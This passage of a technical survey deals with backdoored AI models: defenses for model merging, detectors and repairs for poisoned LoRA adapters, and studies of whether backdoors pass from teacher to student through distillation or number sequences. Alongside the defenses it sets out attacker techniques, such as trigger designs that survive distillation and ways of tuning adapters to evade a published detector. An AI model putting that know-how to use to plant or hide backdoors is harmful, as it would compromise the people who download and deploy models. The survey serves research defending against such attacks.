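The developer doesn't know the trigger but has the suspect training data, or a sample of perhaps 1% of it. The method treats the examples the model is most confident about as poisoned and a random sample as clean. The repair can work even when these guesses are quite inaccurate. On news topics, it still worked when 70% of the supposedly clean sample was poisoned, but at 80% the attack success rate was 99.8%.

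On short movie reviews, averaging RoBERTa-large with a single partner left ASRs of 56% to 84% for four kinds of trigger. Guided substitution with the same partner left ASRs of 2% to 10%, about the same as a clean model, but lowered accuracy from about 96% to 92%. The partner alone had an accuracy of 89.1% and ASRs of at most 13.7%, so a developer could have used it instead and lost only two or three more points of accuracy. The method was more useful on news topics, where the partner alone was 70.2% accurate and the repaired model was at least 90.4% accurate, with no ASR above 6.5%. It also worked on three 7-billion-parameter language models trained with LoRA, where ASRs on movie reviews were at most 16.4%.

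The partner may also have a backdoor. A partner with a different trigger word still reduced the ASR to 6.9%, but one with the same backdoor left it at 100%. An attacker who knew about the defense could exploit this by publishing several models with the same backdoor. Tong and colleagues tested only ordinary data poisoning by attackers who had not planned for the defense.

A low ASR after a repair also doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) showed that attackers can use leftover features to reactivate a backdoor, and one of the attacks only requires querying the model. Tong and colleagues report that their repaired models resisted attempts to restore the backdoor by further tuning.

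Li and colleagues developed a version that doesn't need the suspect training data. Their module-switching defense builds a model from alternating parts of two or more suspect models. A search based only on the architecture finds arrangements in which connected parts mostly come from different models, which should break any backdoor that spans several layers. The user then picks one of these arrangements using 20 to 50 clean examples per class. For simplified networks with two linear layers, Li and colleagues proved that the two possible swaps, on average, produce outputs at least as far from the backdoored models' outputs as weight averaging does, though one of the two can still do worse than averaging.

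### Adding an opposing task vector

Subtracting a backdoor vector, as Pawlak and colleagues proposed, keeps all the tasks in one model but also changes weights that those tasks need. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, found that on a merge of six CLIP models it cost 21 points of accuracy and still left BadMerging with an ASR of 64%. Their own method, Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), trains an extra task vector to counteract the backdoor and mixes it into the merge:

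θ′ = θ_pre + (1 − α) Δθ_merged + α Δθ_anti

The extra vector has to work in combination with the merged model, at whatever α the user chooses. Building the combined model at every training step would be slow, so LFPM uses the regularity that Zhou's team found in fine-tunes of one base model:

f((1 − α) θ_merged + α θ_anti) ≈ (1 − α) f(θ_merged) + α f(θ_anti)

Here f gives a model's features, the internal vector it computes for an image. LFPM can estimate what the combined model would do by running the two models separately and mixing their features. The estimate is less reliable when the models' weights are far apart. Zhu and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error that quadruples when the distance between the weights doubles.

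LFPM also needs a substitute for the trigger. It uses 10,000 labeled ImageNet photographs to split the features into a part the classifier needs for correct labels and a remainder. It then learns a pattern that, when added to a photograph, leaves the useful part unchanged in the base model but strongly shifts the remainder in the merged model. The pattern must also shift the features of all photographs toward the same point, as a real trigger tends to do.

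In the last stage, the new model is trained to label photographs with this pattern correctly, even when its features are mixed with the merged model's. During training, LFPM keeps altering the pattern slightly to make it harder to resist, so the result does not depend on guessing the trigger exactly. Unlike DAM, LFPM needs no images from the tasks in the merge.

In the main tests, the attacker contributed a CIFAR100 model and targeted car recognition. The table gives the average accuracy over six tasks and then the ASR on cars, both in percent. SAM and PAM are more general training methods that look for weights whose loss changes little when the weights shift. PAM comes from *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*.

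| Defense | BadMerging, full fine-tuning | LoBAM, LoRA | Attacker who knows LFPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 / 98.4 | 58.4 / 86.1 | 62.7 / 100.0 |
| Vector subtraction | 42.9 / 64.2 | 38.8 / 8.6 | 44.0 / 80.1 |
| SAM | 40.6 / 10.0 | 53.7 / 3.2 | 41.1 / 32.3 |
| PAM | 46.7 / 4.4 | 52.2 / 3.1 | 49.1 / 18.1 |
| LFPM | 58.7 / 0.5 | 54.5 / 3.8 | 57.1 / 2.4 |

LFPM was clearly the best defense against BadMerging, but the simpler SAM did about as well against LoBAM. LFPM's average accuracy also obscures large losses on two tasks. Under BadMerging, accuracy fell from 62.2% to 45.7% on satellite images and from 43.1% to 33.3% on traffic signs, while the other four tasks lost at most three points.

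The BadMerging trigger already fooled the separate car model 79.3% of the time, although the attacker had not touched that model. Most of the attack's success on cars therefore came from an adversarial pattern. LFPM reduced the attack success rate far below the clean model's rate because it trains the merged model to resist such patterns. These results don't show how well LFPM would remove a backdoor that uses a plain patch, like those that Pawlak's team strengthened by combining vectors.

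The attacker in the last column uses training to make the features of triggered images resemble those of clean images from the target class, which makes the two parts of the features harder to separate. The attack also aims to keep working when LFPM mixes in its own features. LFPM held up well, but this attacker did not use LFPM's output to adjust the backdoor during training. Doing so would be a harder test.

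Zhu and colleagues tested only image classifiers. For language models, *Plato's Form* (2026) describes a purification service that uses a pool of known backdoor vectors. The operator can tailor this pool to the attacks it expects. The service repairs a single submitted model, which is a different problem from defending a merge of several tasks.

### Scoring each source

DAM's confidence measure doesn't apply to image generators, which have no classes to choose from. *DiffSafeMerge* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) proposed a defense for merging diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. The defense removes one source model's contribution to one block of layers at a time and measures how the output changes, both with ordinary noise and with noise that contains fixed disturbances such as patches or textures. A contribution counts as risky if it reacts strongly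 to the disturbances, does so in a similar way at several merging ratios, and can be removed with little harm to normal denoising. The method shrinks risky contributions toward the base model as far as possible without raising the error on clean pictures by more than 2%. It needs only four to eight clean, unlabeled pictures.

Simple averaging alone reduced the ASR to zero in 10 of the 14 test cases. In the other four, it left ASRs of 0.2%, 48%, 100% and 100%, and DiffSafeMerge reduced all of them to zero. In the two cases at 100%, however, averaging had also ruined the model's ordinary pictures, so a user would probably have discarded those merges anyway. The pictures' FID, a measure of statistical distance from real pictures, was above 420, compared with about 50 for a merge of clean models.

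It is also unclear whether the risk scores find the backdoor. In one of these cases, shrinking randomly chosen blocks also reduced the ASR to zero. Shrinking all contributions equally did the same and gave better pictures than DiffSafeMerge. The method can be fragile, since using 16 clean pictures instead of eight left the ASR at 100%. Zhang and colleagues also trained an attack against the exact risk score, and its ASR was still zero under the defense. They don't report its ASR without the defense, so the attack may simply have been weak.

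### Backdoors that no component contains

In all these experiments, at least one model had a working backdoor before the merge, so they did not test attacks such as MergeBackdoor, whose components are harmless separately. DAM and LFPM search for a substitute trigger in the merged model, so they might find a backdoor that appears only there. DiffSafeMerge might also flag either half of a split backdoor, because it measures each source's effect inside a merge and removing either half would stop the attack.

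Guided substitution has less information to use against a split backdoor. It scores each change by how far the ASR falls on examples that look poisoned, and a component with no working backdoor may provide no such examples. Swapping parts could even activate a split backdoor more strongly than averaging does. In the earlier example, one model had weights of 6 and 0, the other had weights of 0 and 6, and averaging them gave the trigger an effect of 9. Taking the early layer from the first model and the later layer from the second gives 6 × 6 = 36, while the opposite swap gives zero. A user who compared the two swaps on clean examples might see no difference.

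## Detecting and repairing backdoored adapters

Inspecting an adapter is easier than inspecting a whole model because the suspect change comes in a separate file. If a user trusts the base model, anything harmful must come from the adapter's update, ΔW = BA. Software can examine ΔW without running the model or knowing the trigger, whereas behavioral probing needs test phrases that include something close to the trigger.

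### A classifier for adapter weights

In November 2024, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network, PEFTGuard, to tell backdoored adapters from clean ones. They built a collection of 13,300 adapters covering several base models, tasks and types of trigger, with 250 clean and 250 backdoored adapters in most settings. PEFTGuard multiplies each pair of low-rank matrices, B and A, so that adapters of different ranks produce matrices of the same shape, and then stacks these products. For Llama-2-7B, with two adapted attention matrices in each of 32 layers, the stack is 64 matrices of 4096 × 4096 numbers. One layer of the classifier condenses the stack, and the remaining layers classify the adapter as backdoored or clean.

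Classifiers for detecting backdoored adapters were 98% to 100% accurate when the training and test adapters came from the same setting. A classifier trained on LoRA adapters was also at least 99% accurate on three variants of LoRA (QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA). On a fourth, AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training, its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. Its ranking of the AdaLoRA adapters was worse than guessing, because it gave clean adapters higher backdoor scores than backdoored ones.

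The AdaLoRA result suggests that PEFTGuard detects traces of poisoned training, whether or not the training produced a working backdoor. The poisoned AdaLoRA adapters had an average attack success rate (ASR) of only 11.2%, yet a classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters perfectly separated them from clean ones. Sun and colleagues wanted to catch weak backdoors, which is useful. But if the same trace can point in opposite directions in two kinds of adapter, it is not a general sign of a backdoor.

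Detection was less accurate on unfamiliar triggers. Sun and colleagues trained each classifier on adapters with one of four kinds of trigger (rare words, an inserted sentence, a sentence structure or a writing style) and tested it on the other three. In 11 of the 12 combinations, accuracy was between 50% and 64%. Training on three kinds and averaging the weights of three classifiers raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%, but the unseen adapters still had the same task, target label and poisoning rate as the training ones. In a harder test, PEFTGuard missed all of the blended adapters from Chen's team.

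### Twenty numbers per adapter

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, replaced the large classifier with a few statistics. They reasoned that a backdoor often links a simple trigger to a simple response, so it may concentrate the update in one strong direction. The singular values of ΔW, written σ₁, σ₂ and so on from largest to smallest, measure how strongly it acts in each of its main directions. The detector computes five statistics:

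- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size of the update, √(Σ σ_j²)
- the concentration, E = σ₁ / Σ σ_j
- the entropy, H = −Σ p_j ln p_j, where p_j = σ_j / Σ σ_j
- the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are far from the average

Suppose ΔW is a 2×2 matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its singular values are 3 and 1, so σ₁ is 3, the size is √10 ≈ 3.16, the concentration is 3/4 and the entropy is about 0.56. The four entries have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.5, and the average fourth power of their deviations is 4.5, so the kurtosis is 4.5 / 1.5² = 2. If the second diagonal entry were 0.1, the concentration would rise to 0.97 and the entropy would fall to 0.14. Backdoored adapters are supposed to have higher concentration and lower entropy than clean ones.

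Computing the five statistics for each of four attention matrices gives 20 numbers. A logistic regression weights them and turns the sum into a probability that the adapter is poisoned. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate regression for each model family (Llama, Qwen and Gemma) on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Each regression then correctly classified all 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters from its family.

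The test was easy in several ways. The new poisoned adapters had the same two triggers as the training ones. All the adapters in the main experiments changed only the attention matrices of one late layer, while most adapters in use change many layers. The clean training adapters were trained on eight datasets, on subjects from arithmetic to programming. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues give the triggers and poisoning rates for the poisoned adapters but not the underlying tasks, so the regression could have learned to detect differences between datasets rather than poisoning. Sun's sentiment and news adapters avoid this problem because the clean and poisoned ones were trained on samples of the same data.

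No single statistic worked for every model family. Kurtosis alone nearly separated the backdoored Llama adapters from the clean ones but was much less reliable for the other two families. Lelle's weight statistics likewise worked on a small Qwen model but not on a larger one.

Both PEFTGuard and the spectral detector read only attention matrices. Liu's team got its strongest results with backdoors trained into the feed-forward layers alone. If an attacker merges such a backdoor with a clean adapter, the attention matrices contain only the clean adapter's changes, so neither detector, as tested, would find the backdoor.

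### Describing a change in words

A weight change can sometimes reveal what the attacker wants the model to write. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared the strongest direction of one Llama matrix with the vector for each vocabulary token. A token from the attacker's message ranked about fifth on average when 5% of the training examples were poisoned, but was usually outside the top 20 when 1% were.

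In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) asked whether a language model could use this kind of evidence. A script compared an updated model with its base and wrote a one-page summary of the tokens that the weight change affected most. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then read the page, six example tasks and a short description of what the update was supposed to change. The backdoor made the small model Gemma 3 270M write code that sent web requests to the wrong host when the prompt contained the trigger.

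GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes, describing the change correctly each time, and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirection, it flagged none of the 47. A short rule-based script also flagged 40, with 26 false alarms. In the planned comparison on a wider set of cases, GPT-6 Astra's advantage over the script was not statistically significant. GPT-6 Astra also missed every backdoor that changed a single character of the host name.

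The method flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters. One of the page's two tables was empty because it covers the last feed-forward layer, which these adapters didn't change. The other rarely showed the attacker's word. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this page than against reading adapter weights in general.

A simple test that runs the model did much better. Bulut gave the base model and the adapted model the same six tasks with their correct answers, and listed the tokens that the adapter made more likely. From these lists, GPT-6 Astra flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and one of 48 clean ones. The test worked even though none of the tasks contained the trigger, because the backdoor slightly raised the probability of the wrong host on ordinary inputs too, without changing the answer.

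Bulut also tested harmless rules that apply only when a phrase appears, which the two trained detectors had not been tested on. Businesses may want such rules, and a detector that looks for narrow changes could mistake them for backdoors. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of 16 fully fine-tuned models with harmless rules. When the description permitted the redirection, it flagged only one of the 47 models with that behavior. A classifier given only weights can't distinguish an attack from permitted behavior, because the same change may be an attack for one customer and a requested feature for another.

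### Watching for spikes

A user may prefer to keep a suspect adapter and block the inputs that trigger it. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, do this by monitoring the r numbers that the matrix A computes for each token. They found that a trigger produces unusually large values at a few token positions. For each adapted matrix, the method takes the largest magnitude M over the prompt's tokens and the average magnitude ā, and computes

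s = M ln(1 + M / ā)

If four tokens have magnitudes of 1, 1, 1 and 5, then M is 5, ā is 2 and the score is about 6.3. If all four have a magnitude of 5, the score is only 3.5, because the activity is not concentrated.

Before the adapter is used, LoRAScan runs 40 ordinary prompts through it and selects the 5% of adapted matrices whose scores vary least. For each new prompt, it averages the standardized scores of those matrices and rejects the prompt if the average is too high. The method rejected 98.49% of triggered inputs with the selected matrices, compared with 81.2% with all the adapted matrices and 54.9% with a random 5%.

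The test covered 75 adapters on five base models. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or insert negative phrases. The five attacks used a fixed word (BadNets), a phrase (VPI and Sleeper), several pieces that had to appear together in order (CTBA) or several independent triggers (MTBA).

LoRAScan also rejected 3.4% of ordinary prompts. Obidov and colleagues had set the threshold so that only about 0.1% of ordinary prompts would exceed it if the scores were normally distributed, which they evidently weren't. All 75 adapters were backdoored, so the rejection rate for clean adapters, which most users would have, is unknown. It could be higher or lower, since the method sets a new threshold for each adapter.

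### Repairing an adapter

Sun and colleagues tried three repairs on a Llama-2-7B adapter for judging movie reviews, using 5,000 clean reviews. Further training on these reviews lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 9.8% and accuracy from 96.9% to 93.9%. Fine-mixing, which first mixes the suspect weights with the base model's, gave an ASR of 7.2% and an accuracy of 96.1%. Clean adapters gave the attacker's answer 4.6% of the time, so little of the backdoor remained. A third method, preference training on triggered texts with normal answers, removed the backdoor but cut accuracy to 64.6%, and it requires knowing the trigger. These results cover one adapter and one trigger, an inserted sentence. The adapters that Dong's team poisoned kept their backdoors through long training on clean data.

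In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) correct the model's internal values as it runs, without changing the adapter's weights. They looked at backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. At each layer, they subtract the average internal vector for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, which gives a direction associated with refusing. Backdoored adapters turned this direction further away from the base model's than a clean adapter did, even without the trigger.

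The patch adds a fixed vector to the internal state h in each of the last eight layers:

h′ = h + 1.1 b + 0.6 o

Here b is the base model's refusal direction and o is the part of the adapted model's refusal direction perpendicular to b, both scaled to length 1. For example, if b is (1, 0) and the adapted model's direction is (0.6, 0.8), then o is (0, 1) and the patch adds (1.1, 0.6). Building the patch took about 15 seconds and needed no triggered examples.

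The table gives the ASR, in percent, before and after the patch for adapters trained on school mathematics.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72 → 22 | 69 → 34 | 83 → 52 |
| VPI | 78 → 56 | 78 → 55 | 76 → 54 |
| Sleeper | 83 → 44 | 79 → 51 | 81 → 56 |
| CTBA | 83 → 46 | 75 → 31 | 82 → 58 |
| MTBA | 69 → 26 | 69 → 30 | 70 → 32 |
| Average | 77 → 39 | 74 → 40 | 78 → 50 |

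Mathematics scores fell by only one to two points on average, but the backdoor still worked on 40% to 50% of attempts. With adapters trained on commonsense questions, the patch lowered Mistral's average ASR only from 79% to 71%. The patch adds the same push toward refusal to every input, so it counteracts the effect of these backdoors without removing the link to the trigger. There is no obvious reason it would stop a backdoor that inserts an advertisement or a wrong label.

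### Attackers who know the detector

Anyone can train a copy of a published detector and use it to adjust an adapter before uploading it. Sun and colleagues tested this by slightly changing the weights of backdoored adapters to make their own copy of PEFTGuard less likely to flag them. They conclude that evasion badly damages the adapter, but with one technique, 34% of the altered adapters escaped detection while the average ASR was still 94% and accuracy had not changed. With another, 65% escaped at an ASR of 79%. An attacker needs only one adapter that escapes detection and can discard the rest.

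These attackers altered finished adapters. Training an adapter from the start to evade a defense may work better, and Huo and colleagues tried this against their own patch. They added a penalty to the backdoor training that kept the adapter's refusal directions close to the base model's. The patch had reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by a relative 56% on average for the earlier adapters, but reduced it by only 22% for the new ones. For the BadNets attack, the ASR after patching was 61% with the new adapters, up from 21% with the earlier ones.

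Obidov and colleagues suggest that attackers could train an adapter to avoid activation spikes, but they did not test this. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know about their detector. In their measurements, clean and poisoned adapters were much harder to tell apart when the adapter changed an early layer instead of a late one, so an attacker might evade the detector by targeting an early layer.

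### When backdoors are rare

A small error rate becomes a problem when a hub screens many adapters, even if attackers don't try to evade detection. Suppose one adapter in 10,000 has a backdoor and a detector misclassifies 1% of both backdoored and clean adapters. Among 10,000 adapters, it will probably catch the backdoored one, but it will also flag about 100 of the 9,999 clean ones, so only about one flagged adapter in 100 would be malicious. At the 2.2% false-alarm rate that Bulut measured on full fine-tunes, there would be about 220 false alarms.

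The tests behind the perfect scores were too small to show that false alarms are rare. A detector that raises no false alarms on 50 clean adapters could still have a true false alarm rate of almost 6%, which would mean nearly 600 false alarms in the example. Researchers would need to test about 30,000 clean adapters without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most one in 10,000.

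A second test can remove most of the false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. Bulut's comparison of model outputs wrongly flagged one clean adapter in 48, so it might reduce 100 false alarms to about two, while missing roughly one backdoored adapter in seven. A second classifier trained on similar adapter weights would probably help less because it would share many of the first one's errors.

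False alarms matter less to someone choosing a single adapter, who can usually pick another. In the same example, passing the test would lower the chance of a backdoor from one in 10,000 to about one in a million. That holds only if attackers don't run the same detector before uploading. If they upload only adapters that pass, passing is almost no evidence that an adapter is clean.

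## Whether backdoors pass from teacher to student in language models

A user who can't tell whether a downloaded language model has a backdoor may train another model to imitate it instead of running it. With image classifiers, distillation on clean pictures removed most ordinary backdoors. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested whether this also holds for models that write free text.

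They took six backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B, each meant to answer harmful requests when its trigger was present. Five had the kinds of trigger that Obidov's team later looked for in adapters, and the sixth came from poisoned human feedback. They used each as the teacher for a clean Llama-2-7B-chat model, with logit distillation on Alpaca, a public set of general instructions. The table gives the percentage of 300 harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

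| Backdoor | Teacher, with trigger | Student, with trigger | Student, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 23.3 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| MTBA | 10.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| CTBA | 36.7 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Sleeper | 21.0 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| VPI | 19.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Poisoned feedback | 93.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Five of the teachers had weak backdoors, so their students had little to inherit. The sixth result is more informative, because the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 93.3% in the teacher to almost the no-trigger rate in the student. De Muri and colleagues attribute this to the choice of trigger. Attackers pick rare words to avoid setting off the backdoor by accident, and these words hardly ever occur in Alpaca, so the student trains almost entirely on the teacher's normal behavior.

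### A trigger made of common words

De Muri and colleagues then designed T-MTB (transferable multi-token backdoor) to get around this problem. Its trigger consists of several words that are common separately but rarely occur together. Suppose each of three words appears in 5% of 50,000 instructions, independently of the others. About 7,100 instructions contain at least one of the words, but only about six contain all three. The teacher therefore almost never shows the full backdoor during distillation. But a single trigger word slightly raises the probability of the behavior the attacker wants, and the student learns this small shift from thousands of examples. When a prompt contains all three words, the shifts can add up to a working backdoor.

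To test this explanation, the team removed from Alpaca every instruction that contained a trigger word, then gradually put them back. The more of these instructions the student saw, the stronger its backdoor became, and most of the effect came from instructions with exactly one trigger word.

The strongest students had ASRs of about 60%, but some of these figures overstate the backdoor. The table shows three pairs of models, with two backdoors. Each cell gives the student's false trigger rate (FTR) followed by its ASR, both in percent.

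| Teacher and student | Answers harmful requests | Answers in French |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 45.3 / 63.3 | 1.7 / 49.7 |
| Llama-2 7B to Llama-2 7B | 5.1 / 25.3 | 1.9 / 62.8 |
| Llama-2 7B to Mistral 7B | 21.1 / 20.7 | 3.3 / 68.6 |

The Qwen student answered nearly half of the harmful requests without the trigger, and the trigger raised that share by only 18 percentage points. It added nothing in the Mistral student. Distillation had mostly made these two students less safe in general. The French backdoor gives much clearer evidence, because the students almost never answered in French without the trigger.

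The attacker also has to guess roughly what data the user will choose. In one experiment with Llama 3 models, triggers chosen for Alpaca gave an ASR of 23.9% when the user distilled on Alpaca, but only 7.8% on real conversations and 8.9% on programming tasks. Students of clean teachers gave harmful answers about 10% of the time, so the last two figures show no backdoor. Choosing trigger words from all three datasets gave ASRs of 16.9% on Alpaca, 59.9% on the conversations and 36.9% on the programming tasks. In the main experiments, which used the best-performing way of choosing words for each dataset, the backdoor often reached students trained on data the attacker had not planned for.

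### What probabilities reveal and sampled text hides

All these students learned from the teacher's probabilities. Sequence distillation uses only the teacher's text, which gives the student much less information about a small shift in those probabilities.

Suppose a trigger word raises the probability of some token from 0.02 to 0.05. In logit distillation, the student sees the higher number the first time the word appears. In sequence distillation it sees only whether the teacher wrote the token. Among 300 responses to prompts without the word and 300 to prompts with it, the token would appear about 6 and 15 times. The standard error of the difference between the two shares is

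√( (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 300 ) ≈ 0.015

The true difference of 0.03 is only twice that, so it takes about 300 draws per condition to distinguish it from chance. Randomly sampled text pushes the student in the right direction on average, but with a lot of noise. If the teacher always writes its most probable token, a shift this small may never appear in its text.

Mansurov and colleagues compared the two methods directly in October 2026. Their teachers refused at least 98.5% of prompts containing the trigger. The students trained on 3,000 examples, which were either ordinary questions from the public instruction dataset Dolly or sequences of numbers. The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts that each student refused when the trigger followed the T-MTB design.

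| Student | Dolly, probabilities | Dolly, text | Numbers, probabilities | Numbers, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4B | 85.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2B | 56.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The two Dolly columns use the same prompts, so the large difference between them comes from the training method. Across all four triggers tested, students trained on text refused 1.7% of triggered prompts, compared with 2.2% for untouched base models.

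Rare triggers transferred better here than in De Muri's tests. With distillation from probabilities on Dolly, a nonsense word and two arbitrary numbers produced refusal rates of 41.5% to 46.0% in Gemma-4B. The frequency of the trigger words therefore matters a great deal but can't fully explain whether a backdoor transfers. The behavior may matter too, since chat models are already trained to refuse some requests, while the behavior in De Muri's tests went against the students' safety training.

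The way researchers count successes can also hide a backdoor completely. The teachers had learned one fixed refusal sentence, and when Mansurov and colleagues searched for that exact sentence, every student scored 0.0% because the students worded their refusals differently. The higher figures come from using a language model to judge whether each answer was a refusal. Its judgments matched those of human readers on 98% of a sample of 50. Most of the results rest on a single training run.

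### When the student writes the text

In on-policy distillation, the user supplies only prompts, the student writes responses, and the teacher assesses them. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, tested whether a backdoor can pass from teacher to student this way when a few prompts contain the trigger. An attacker could arrange this by publishing prompts along with the teacher, or by choosing as the trigger an uncommon word that already occurs in public datasets.

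The next table compares methods when 2% of the prompts contained the trigger. The teacher and student were both Llama-3.2-3B models, and the backdoor produced harmful answers. All figures are percentages.

| Method | ASR | FTR |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 89.2 | 15.8 |
| Logit distillation on the teacher's text | 61.7 | 8.3 |
| Sequence distillation | 56.7 | 6.7 |
| On-policy loss on the teacher's text | 53.3 | 16.7 |

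Sequence distillation worked for the attacker here, unlike in Mansurov's experiments, because the teacher was given prompts containing the trigger and its harmful answers went straight into the training data. On-policy distillation was still much more effective because it trained on the student's own text. Its loss function doesn't explain the difference, since the same loss gave the lowest ASR when applied to text the teacher had written (last row). The FTR of the on-policy students varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 13.8 points, so some of them would have looked unsafe in an ordinary test.

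The backdoor still passed to the student when Fu and colleagues deleted all harmful responses before the teacher assessed them, and it again grew stronger as the share of triggered prompts rose. They deleted the responses to test whether a feedback loop explained the earlier result. The student could occasionally write a harmful answer by chance, and the teacher's high probabilities would then encourage more.

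Even a refusal can teach the backdoor. In one common form of on-policy distillation, each token v that the student writes gets the score

r = ln q(v) − ln p(v)

where q is the teacher's probability and p the student's. A positive score makes the token more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the student begins a refusal with a token to which it gives a probability of 0.90. Without the trigger, the teacher gives that token 0.95, and the score is +0.05. With the trigger, the teacher gives it 0.10, and the score is −2.2. The student has written nothing harmful, but it learns not to refuse when the trigger is present.

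Fu and colleagues confirmed that the student learns from this difference in the teacher's probabilities. They made two versions of each prompt, one with the trigger and one without, averaged the teacher's log-probabilities for the two, and trained the student on that average for both. The gap between ASR and FTR fell almost to zero, so triggered prompts alone do not create the backdoor. Swapping the teacher's probabilities between the two versions in half of the pairs also narrowed the gap, and sometimes reversed it.

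A low ASR may only mean that training stopped early. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (Luo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found this in tests with Qwen2.5 models, where the teachers were meant to make students safer. With 10 triggered prompts in a dataset of about 1,000, a 3-billion-parameter student with a teacher of the same size had an ASR near zero after eight passes through the data and about 67% after 16. When the teacher was larger than the student, 10 triggered prompts had no effect in 16 passes, but when 3% of the prompts were triggered, the smallest student had an ASR of 81%.

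Without the trigger, the students in the main experiments gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of harmful requests, a lower rate than before distillation. A developer running an ordinary safety test would conclude that the training had worked.

The backdoor also transferred faster when the student learned more from each position in the text. Many developers compare the teacher's and student's probabilities for the student's several most likely tokens, instead of only the token it wrote. With 10 triggered prompts, this method produced ASRs above 40% after 12 passes, while comparing only the written token produced ASRs near zero.

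### Backdoors carried by number sequences

A student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that has no visible connection to the trait, which researchers call subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues prompted a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The preference transferred only when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

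Cloud's team proved a theorem that helps to explain the effect. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, summarize it, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. A simplified calculation shows why. Let Δ be the change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher, and let J describe how the model's outputs on the training text respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student reduces the squared difference with learning rate η, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The inner product of that change with Δ is

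Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

This number is never negative, so the student doesn't move away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. With a different base model, the student has a different J and the argument fails. The calculation concerns the weights as a whole, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular behavior will pass to the student.

A backdoor is harder to pass on than a preference for owls, because the student must learn both a behavior and the condition that triggers it. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The teacher then generated number sequences. The student trained on about 90,000 of them, without seeing any names or French, and learned to match the teacher's probabilities only for tokens that can occur in such sequences.

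On average over three runs, the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of prompts with male names or no name. The rate for female names ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across runs, and the teachers' rate was 95.5%. For female names that the teachers had not been trained on, the students' rate was 20.2%, so they had learned something about female names as a category.

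The backdoor also passed through sampled tokens alone, but this took far more data. Dubiński and colleagues trained another student on 4.5 million sequences without the teacher's probabilities. It first answered prompts with female names in French after about 3.4 million examples. The rate of French answers to these prompts peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. This student learned from a different kind of teacher, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much the probabilities help transfer the backdoor.

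Mansurov's nearly complete failure with numbers is compatible with these results. Mansurov's students made three passes through 3,000 sequences, or 9,000 training examples. Dubiński's main students made 16 passes through 90,000 sequences, or 1.44 million examples, 160 times as many. Dubiński and colleagues also kept only the half of the sequences that were most characteristic of the teacher, and updated only the attention layers, which strengthened the transfer. A user would have little reason to do either, although an attacker who publishes a dataset could select the sequences. Even Mansurov's small datasets transferred some backdoors when the student was given the teacher's probabilities. When the trigger was a number, Gemma-4B refused 35.0% of triggered prompts in one case and 16.0% in another.

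Traits that affect every response need much less data to pass from teacher to student. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) suppressed a teacher's tendency to refuse while it answered at most 1,000 harmless prompts, then trained a student on the text alone. With Qwen2.5-7B, the teacher's rate of harmful answers rose from 4% to 92%. Its student reached 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the normal teacher, so the student picked up (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 61%, of the change. For Llama-2, the highest reliable estimates of this share were 25% to 32%. The experiment used no trigger, so the teacher was in its altered state whenever it wrote. A backdoored teacher is in its normal state when it writes nearly all the text a user collects, which leaves only faint traces for a student to learn from.

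### Inherited from the teacher or learned from the data

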